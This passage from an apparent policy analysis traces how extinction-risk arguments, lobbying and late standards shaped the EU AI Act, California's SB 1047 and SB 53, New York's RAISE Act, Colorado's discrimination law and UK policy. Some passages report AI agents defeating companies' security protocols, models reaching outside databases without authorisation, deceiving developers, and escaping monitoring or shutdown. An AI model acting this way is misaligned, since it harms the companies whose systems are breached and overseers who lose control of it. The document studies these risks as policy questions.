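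Organisations that worry about existential risk responded within four months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. According to a literature note on the paper, the institute asked lawmakers to account for AI's "full (and future) risks", but gave a present-day example, the language model GPT-3 linking Muslims with violence. Six days later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, a response by Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021).

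These were two of hundreds of respondents. The political scientist Onur Bakiner studied 302 responses to the draft Act for the sociotechnical imaginaries they contained. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can or should guide technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with the lawmakers about what AI's characteristics meant for regulation. These disagreements don't fit the idea that lawmakers simply absorbed one dominant story about the future. But the study describes what people told the Commission, and it counts a response that the Commission ignored the same as one that changed an article of the Act.

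The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, acted first. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed an article on general-purpose systems in November 2021. France chaired next and had a text with a definition ready for discussion in May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

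That month the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) set out the case for such rules without mentioning extinction. The institute argued that one flaw in a general-purpose model could spread to hundreds of products built on it, and noted that a chatbot based on GPT-3 had told someone to commit suicide. It also argued that if the Act left these models out, small European businesses would have to make American companies' technology comply, which might be impossible. It wanted an outside body to check each system before sale. In October the institute published a letter from ten organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reproduces part of the letter.

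The Council of the EU says it adopted its position, which included some obligations for general-purpose systems, on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the release cannot explain why the Council took up the subject. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that ChatGPT made an existing gap "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk helped shape these provisions and has a reason to credit the people who spotted the gap early, but the dates support the argument.

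### What ChatGPT and the extinction warnings added

The Council had left most of the difficult decisions about general-purpose systems to the Commission. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted more in the law itself. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament replaced that idea with a separate article on foundation models, an earlier term for roughly what are now called general-purpose models. The article would have made providers demonstrate the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

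The warnings of 2023 reached the people writing this text. In April, Benifei, Tudorache and other members of the Parliament replied publicly to the letter calling for a pause in training. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules tailored to foundation models. The pause letter may have added to the urgency. The one-sentence extinction statement came too late to start the process, because it appeared almost three weeks after the Parliament's committees approved the article on 11 May.

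Bareis and colleagues cite Ursula von der Leyen's September 2023 speech, which repeated that statement almost word for word, as a sign that the narrative was already turning into policy decisions. By then, however, both the Council and the Parliament had adopted positions that put duties on general-purpose models, so the speech could have influenced only what the negotiators did afterward.

Lawmakers then added the stricter tier. Those who feared catastrophe had a reason to single out the most capable models, but so did companies that wanted to keep the rest of their models out of the law. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google told governments in early September that the Act should cover foundation models only if they were among the most capable and were being used for a high-risk purpose. Either fear of catastrophe or lobbying for a narrower law could have led to such a tier,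 so we can't infer from its existence which one did. Still, the tier is the part of the general-purpose rules that most plausibly owes something to extinction talk.

### Lobbying and the three governments

Shortly before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI told European officials that they should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Microsoft said the same in March 2023. In May, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He later withdrew the threat.

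Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Eighty-four were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. Microsoft asked governments to delete references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

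European companies objected too. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023. He said the Parliament's draft would in effect prohibit European language models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models. According to Fortune (2023), they wanted providers to regulate themselves, so that the ChatGPT app would face rules for high-risk uses but GPT-4, the model behind it, would not. Fortune and *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) both attribute the three governments' position largely to a wish to protect Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha.

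None of the three governments seems to have treated the extinction warnings as decisive, though some of the most famous people in the field had issued them. The hope of building a European rival to OpenAI mattered more to them. They lost on the main point when negotiators agreed on 9 December 2023, after a 36-hour session, to keep binding duties and the stricter tier. Mistral did benefit from the lighter duties for open-source models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) recounts that President Emmanuel Macron had lobbied openly for those lighter duties.

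The December agreement showed that Corporate Europe Observatory had spoken too soon in November, when it said the technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the rules. Meeting counts measure access, and an industry that gets 84 of 97 meetings may still get a law it opposed. Specific requests are more informative than meeting counts. For example, the Future of Life Institute wanted an outside body to check every general-purpose system, and the final Act did not require this.

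### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic risk in general terms and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. According to Uuk, more than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

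The safety chapter lists four risks that a provider in the stricter tier must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The company has to test the model for signs of loss of control, estimate how likely and severe it is, and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) reviews the Code's commitments, under which signatories write their own safety framework and their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must also use safeguards that withstand attacks, keep monitoring after release, give named executives responsibility, and record the results in a report on each model. The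 same procedure applies to the other three risks.

A threat to fundamental rights can also be a systemic risk, but the Code treats it differently. A company must consider whether its model poses such a threat, but it has to follow the full procedure only if it concludes that the model does. The first draft, of November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination alongside loss of control. The final version removed discrimination from the list and kept loss of control.

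This is the best evidence of crowding out in the European case, because it involves a single list in two drafts of the same document. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, chaired one of the working groups. But there are other explanations. Companies wanted a shorter list. According to Agence Europe, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. The drafters could also have reasoned that discrimination depends mostly on how an employer or a bank uses a model, which the rules on high-risk uses already covered.

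Oleart and Flores Moleón compared the Code with ethical guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The guidelines included social and environmental well-being, whereas the Code deals with the technical management of risk and leaves out the environment and the workers who label data. They attribute the change to the influence of large technology companies and a habit of treating political questions as technical ones, without relying on talk of extinction. The comparison is limited because a voluntary statement of ethics can cover almost anything, while a code has to follow the law it implements.

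### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk uses were due to start. The table compares its dates with the original timetable in *Article 113, EU AI Act*.

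| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including the stricter tier | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
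| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus changed three parts of the timetable but not the part on general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for those models on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 3 August 2026).

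For job applicants, the delay can last much longer than sixteen months. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that begins selling a hiring program in 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting those requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day of sale. General laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to the program.

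The Omnibus also strengthened protection against a present-day harm by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to tools built for that purpose, and to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

### Why one set of dates slipped and the other held

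The official explanation is that the technical standards were late. A standard turns a legal duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into something an engineer can test. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2023) reports that the Commission had already asked for standards on high-risk AI in 2021 and that the two European bodies drafting them were behind schedule. The Omnibus adds that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

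Those problems hardly affected general-purpose models. Their providers could follow the Code of Practice, which was ready in July 2025, and they mostly answer to one central AI Office. Their duties had been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Missing standards are therefore the best explanation for both the delay and the difference between the two sets of rules.

Late standards don't explain everything in the Omnibus. It also weakened the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, and extended relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The reason for both changes was competitiveness. At the Paris summit in February 2025, as the think tank ORF (2025) recounts, von der Leyen called for less red tape and announced €200 billion for AI. Her emphasis had changed in under eighteen months, as she had warned of extinction in her September 2023 speech.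 Oleart and Flores Moleón found explicit references to an "AI race" in the Commission's plan for AI later in 2025.

If the race narrative alone explained the delay, the rules on frontier models should have been delayed as well, since countries are racing to build those models. The delay is easier to explain if we also consider which companies bear the compliance costs. Few frontier developers are European, but many European companies make or use high-risk systems, so a Commission that wanted to cut costs for European business would start with the rules on high-risk uses.

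Extinction talk may have helped protect the general-purpose dates by making them harder to attack. When enforcement began, the Commission mentioned public concern about AI "acting outside human control". But it had proposed the Omnibus during the lull in extinction talk between 2023 and 2026, and the Parliament and Council had settled the dates by the end of June 2026, more than two months before Jacob Coxon's warning. Even if the talk did protect those dates, it would not follow that it delayed the other dates.

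The Commission was also late with its guidance on high-risk systems, and some of the officials who could have written it may have been busy with the Code. Testing this would require knowing how the AI Office divided its staff between the two jobs in 2024 and 2025. If officials moved from the guidance to the Code because of fears about loss of control, that would be the kind of crowding out the critics describe.

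### The four questions and the three claims

1. Which future did people invoke? Before 2023, campaigners mostly described biased or unreliable models spreading through the economy. Extinction joined the argument in 2023, and France and Germany answered with the hope of a European ChatGPT. By 2025 the Commission was talking about a race.
2. What rule resulted? The stricter tier addresses large-scale harm and binds model providers through testing, security and incident reports, without a licence. The AI Office has more than 125 staff to enforce this and its other duties, by Uuk's count, and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.
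3. What happened to rules on present-day harms? The Act kept its rules on high-risk uses throughout the arguments of 2023. The Omnibus then postponed them and added the ban on sexual deepfakes.
4. What else could explain the outcome? ChatGPT explains much of the growth in the general-purpose rules, and late standards and competitiveness explain most of the delay for high-risk uses.

There is little evidence that concern about far-future AI crowded out present harms in the Act or the Omnibus. The Parliament strengthened the rules on models without removing those on hiring or credit, and other explanations fit the later delay better. The Code is a partial exception. Together, the Code and the Omnibus leave a gap in which the maker of a hiring program has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027, and the provider of the underlying model does not always have to assess the risk of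 discrimination.

The enabling claim is partly right. People who feared extinction helped get general-purpose models into the Act, but they worked alongside digital rights groups and talked about bias and small businesses. Public warnings probably added urgency in 2023 and may have shaped the stricter tier. Europe would very likely have had some duties on general-purpose models without those warnings, since the Council had agreed to such duties before the warnings began.

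There has been some spillover to present harms too. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and lets it inspect premises and impose fines. The office that checks a chatbot's model for loss of control can therefore also act if the chatbot produces sexual deepfakes. Extinction talk doesn't deserve most of the credit for this, because, as *Artificial intelligence act* records, the European Parliament had already proposed an AI Office in 2023 to coordinate enforcement of the whole Act.

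As for entrenchment, the leading companies fought the general-purpose rules, and the compute threshold exempts most small developers from the most expensive duties. Contrary to the entrenchment claim, the rules also move some compliance work from small businesses to the companies that supply their models. The companies' influence over the content of the rules is a more serious concern, because the Code lets each provider propose how much risk of losing control is acceptable. How much that matters depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a provider's proposal.

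## American states: laws on catastrophe beside laws on present-day harms

American state legislatures consider bills on deepfakes, hiring software, chatbots and rogue AI within the same few months, often in the same committees. If concern about extinction crowds out rules on present-day harms, the effect should appear in these legislatures. California allows the closest comparison because the same governor decided on bills about catastrophic risk and bills about present-day harms within weeks of each other in 2024 and again in 2025.

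### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). An early version gave oversight to a new Frontier Model Division, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later replaced the division with a nine-member board.

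SB 1047 had three sponsoring organisations: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. They responded jointly to the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener's argument for the bill, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," and reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it.

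Industry associations opposed the bill. After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said it would have stifled AI innovation and endangered California's place as the global hub of innovation. This is a local version of the race narrative, in which the state loses its lead if it regulates.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, although the state Senate had first passed it by 32 votes to 1. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill determined which systems to regulate. He argued that a rule for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large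 system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

Newsom's reasoning resembles the argument for regulating uses of AI instead of models. He may have had other motives, since he also noted in the message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

Bareis and colleagues cite critics who argue that bills like SB 1047 steer American debate towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones. California's other AI bills that season mostly addressed present-day harms. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. They included bills on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes and digital copies of dead performers.

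One important bill, AB 2930 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, did fail. It would have made companies check automated decision tools for discrimination. It died without a final Senate vote at the end of August, in the same week that the legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophe. The timing is consistent with SB 1047 crowding out AB 2930, but business groups had also fought AB 2930 hard, and its supporters had already narrowed it to employment in an attempt to save it. Showing that SB 1047 made the difference would require evidence from the negotiations, such as party leaders trading one bill for the other.

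### What SB 53 dropped and kept

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener to try again. On 9 July he expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, with provisions based on the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

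SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators made further concessions to opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

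The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan to manage catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set a standard for the plan. As the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks.

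But the developer must then follow its own plan, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This is an unusually literal case of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, because a company's published promise becomes its legal duty. However, a weak promise creates only a weak duty, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

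The law also provides little money. It includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, partly to widen access to computing power, but those plans take effect only if the legislature funds them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that made it similar to California's SB 53. The amended act adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and is due to take effect in January 2027.

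| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

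In both states, the legislature passed a frontier AI bill out of fear of catastrophe, and the governor then insisted on a milder one. Warnings of catastrophe evidently did more to put the subject on the agenda than to determine how strict the law would be.

### Chatbots and automated managers

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom acted on several bills about present-day harms. He signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Users injured by a violation can sue, whereas only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53's main provisions.

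On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter chatbot bill by Bauer-Kahan, saying it might in effect keep minors from using the products at all. He also vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", by state senator Jerry McNerney. It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped decide whether to discipline or dismiss them, and barred employers from relying on the software alone. Newsom called the notice requirements too broad and pointed to rules that state agencies were already making. Bauer-Kahan's bill on discrimination by automated systems, the successor to AB 2930, stalled, and its supporters postponed it until 2026.

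California's chatbot law addresses a present-day harm and gives victims stronger remedies than the state's catastrophe law, SB 53, does. A critic could still say that California left workers unprotected. The worker bills that failed would have imposed costs on ordinary employers in every industry, who make up a much larger lobby than the few companies that train frontier models. That difference explains why SB 53 passed and the worker bills did not, without any need to credit talk of extinction.

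The legislators behind these two kinds of law overlapped. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had both worked for years on harms to workers and consumers. McNerney also wrote SB 813, on independent checks of AI safety, and Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, on AI auditors. Both bills became law in 2026.

### What a count of laws hides

State lawmakers introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100. In 2025 they introduced more than 1,200 and enacted almost 150. None of the 2024 laws was a frontier law like SB 1047, and only two of the 2025 laws were (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), a little over 1 per cent of that year's total. Illinois also had a frontier law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of the other state AI laws concern particular uses of AI or the government's own use of it. When California enacted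 SB 53, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) named companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions as the main other targets of regulation.

If each of the two frontier laws of 2025 had replaced one other law, the states would have lost two laws out of about 150. Extinction talk therefore probably did not greatly reduce the number of laws on present-day harms. It could still have prevented an important one, since a study commission and a ban on discriminatory software each count as one law.

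Counts mislead in other ways:

- A court may block a law. Within weeks of Newsom signing a bill on election deepfakes in 2024, a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing most of it.
- An agency may make the rule instead. California's civil rights regulator applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems from October 2025, and no count of AI statutes includes that.
- Bills take very different amounts of work. SB 1047 took up far more hearings, lobbying and press coverage than most of the bills that Newsom signed that month, but because of the veto it counts as zero.

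### Colorado

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment resulting from automated decisions. It covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at school. Developers and business users of the software had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Business users also had to assess the software's effects, tell people about it, and let them appeal decisions. The law did not depend on warnings of extinction or how much computing a model had used.

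Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the law but said publicly that he worried about its effect on innovation and about companies having to follow different rules in every state. He asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies, investors and local businesses also pressed for changes. In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly to address a state budget shortfall. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, tried to negotiate a revision during the session, but the talks broke down over how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that used their software. The legislature instead postponed the law to June 2026.

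In May 2026, before that date, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new version drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. It relies mainly on telling people when software contributed to a decision against them and letting them correct the data and request a human review.

People who wanted Colorado's AI law changed predicted that start-ups and jobs would leave for states with lighter rules. This prediction about economic growth delayed protection from present-day harms, which is what critics accuse the extinction narrative of doing. A tracker could count the original law, the postponement and the replacement as three AI laws in three years, though none of them was yet protecting job applicants in December 2026.

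Colorado's law on present-day harms lost most of its force even though no law on catastrophe was competing with it. Extinction talk may still have done harm in other states, but anyone who blames it for the failure of similar bills in California has to explain why the pressures that weakened Colorado's law were not enough to defeat those bills.

### California after the break-ins

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week beginning 8 September 2026. On 18 September, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch". *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites as background AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The order is therefore better evidence for the effect of incidents than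 of Coxon's warning.

Earlier that month Newsom had signed McNerney's SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both bills dated from early 2025, when talk of extinction was at a low point, so the events of September 2026 could at most have helped to get them signed. This fits Kingdon's model, in which a crisis mainly helps proposals that already exist.

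AB 1405 could also help with present-day harms, because the auditors on its register check whether systems comply with state law, which forbids discrimination in hiring. But the register doesn't by itself require an employer to use one of these auditors.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises further recommendations that the state published in November. Under these, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. One of the four outside advisers was Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a document largely about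 discrimination and privacy. The measures are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

The recommendations would also widen incident reporting, probably because the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires reports only of injuries, catastrophes and dangerous deception of the developer. A model that broke into another company's systems without causing any of these would apparently not qualify. Legislators defined incidents with a future catastrophe in mind, and so left out the kind of event that would do most to make such a catastrophe seem possible. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists models' unauthorised access to outside databases among the formerly hypothetical risks that have become "serious, documented concerns".

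### How an expectation became 10^26

A compute threshold is based on an expectation about which future models will be dangerous. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found that language models improved predictably as developers trained them with more computation. People who feared catastrophe inferred that the most dangerous models would be those trained with the most computation. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was apparently more than any model had used at the time. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act adopted the same threshold, so it outlasted the executive order, which President Trump revoked.

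The definition states the computation threshold but not the reasoning behind it. A company's lawyers can therefore check whether a model exceeds the threshold without deciding whether computation makes models dangerous. Each new law that uses the threshold also gives the next legislature a reason to use it, and SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to consider similar thresholds elsewhere.

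For years people expected the threshold to cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, projected that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models above any fixed threshold or keep raising it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise warned that SB 53 might gradually cover more developers. Neither expected frontier models to fall below the threshold.

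On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

Whether SB 53 covers such models depends on what the figure includes. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the law's threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 to turn the model into a new version, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

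*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the original run. This matters because a figure for the original run alone would be of little use in applying SB 53. On that basis, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under Californian law. This is less certain for models built on earlier ones, because the law adds up the computation across versions and Anthropic may not have done so.

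The law still applies to Anthropic, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the line. A commenter who replied to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the line and that several versions of its Opus model were below it. If that is right, Anthropic has to publish a plan, but the plan doesn't have to cover the models below the line. Anthropic also doesn't have to publish a risk summary when it releases one of those models, and the law only encourages it to report incidents that involve them. The California Legislature made the protection for whistleblowers wider, so that it covers dangers from any general-purpose model of a frontier developer.

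Newsom's objection to SB 1047 thus also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, although he had small, specialised models in mind, not leading general-purpose ones. The threshold can also favour the most efficient companies. A challenger without a leader's algorithms may need twice the computation to build an equally capable model, and could then have duties for that model that the leader avoids. The effect is small under SB 53, because a developer with revenue below $500 million must publish only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would be larger under a law that required audits or licences.

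Correcting the threshold will take time. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department reviews only comments that arrived before June 2026. It can still consider new evidence on its own initiative, but the legislature must then act, because it removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition.

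Every replacement has drawbacks. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, the European figure, would cover more of the leading models but also many others. When a draft federal bill used that figure in October 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, complained that it would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A Michigan bill uses spending instead and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending also falls as training becomes more efficient, so a spending threshold could fail in the same way.

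A third option is to measure what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that companies set limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit based on loss alone would have treated all three the same. Anthropic instead proposed testing finished models for their capabilities and their ability to escape monitoring, and measuring how much AI contributes to building its successors.

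California's reviewers must prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Capability tests can't be applied before training because the model doesn't exist yet. Computation is simple and can be estimated in advance, which explains much of its appeal, but outsiders have had trouble verifying it. The same LessWrong commenter had estimated that one generation of Opus models used 3 × 10^26 operations, and had to lower the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure.

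### How the three claims fare in the states

In the state debates, Wiener's allies warned of catastrophe, his opponents warned that California would lose its lead in AI, and Colorado's businesses warned that jobs would leave. The resulting rules on catastrophe apply to a few developers and rely on disclosure, incident reports and modest penalties. Over the same period, the states passed many laws on deepfakes and several on chatbots, while broad rules on automated decisions failed or were narrowed. Lobbying explains much of that difference, and the incidents of 2026 explain at least part of California's return towards stricter rules on frontier models.

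There is little evidence that attention to catastrophe has crowded out laws on present-day harms. Frontier laws are a tiny share of what the states enact, and California acted on chatbots and deepfakes while it was debating catastrophe. The most plausible example of crowding out is the failure of the discrimination bill in August 2024, but Colorado shows that business opposition alone can weaken such a law. Records of how legislative leaders and committee staff divided their time that month could still change this conclusion.

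The enabling claim fits the history of frontier laws well. SB 1047 came from people who feared catastrophe, its veto led to the expert group, and the group's report led to SB 53. California would probably not have passed a law about models that evade their developers' control if nobody had warned of that danger. The benefit for present-day harms is so far mostly potential, and depends on whether the auditors and verification organisations of 2026 ever examine hiring software and whether Congress leaves state laws in force.

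The evidence that these laws entrench incumbents is weak. The industry spent two years making the laws milder, and the revenue threshold exempts small companies from nearly all of the cost. Lobbying to weaken a rule is closer to what Carpenter calls corrosive capture. The compute threshold could come to protect leading companies that train models efficiently if California adds audits and shutdown orders but still bases that threshold on the number of training operations.

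## Britain and the international summits

Britain responded to warnings about frontier models by setting up a public body to test them, whereas California and the European Union passed laws. The British government took up extinction risk in the spring of 2023 and hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November. By December 2026, Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

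On 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, that asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI. These regulators included the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection, and Ofcom, which covers broadcasting and online services. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and get redress (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of AI*, 2024). The white paper created no AI regulator and no new legal duties, and it mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability danger.

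The government's priorities then changed within seven months:

- 24 April 2023: The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models.
- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement mentions "existential threats".
- 7 June: Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety.
- 18 June: Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called that spring for a slower race to "God-like AI", becomes chair of the taskforce.
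- 26 October: Sunak cites the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech and announces an AI Safety Institute, which grows out of the taskforce.
- 1–2 November: Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War.

When the government announced £100 million for the taskforce, it wanted to build Britain's own capability in foundation models and spread their use, as well as make them safe. The pause letter, published a month earlier, may have helped secure the funding, but the original purpose was largely economic. The extinction narrative therefore seems to have influenced how the money was used more than the decision to provide it.

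In the October speech, Sunak also said he would not "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Fear of catastrophe thus created a protected space for researchers, in van Lente's sense, and gave ministers a reason to delay a law.

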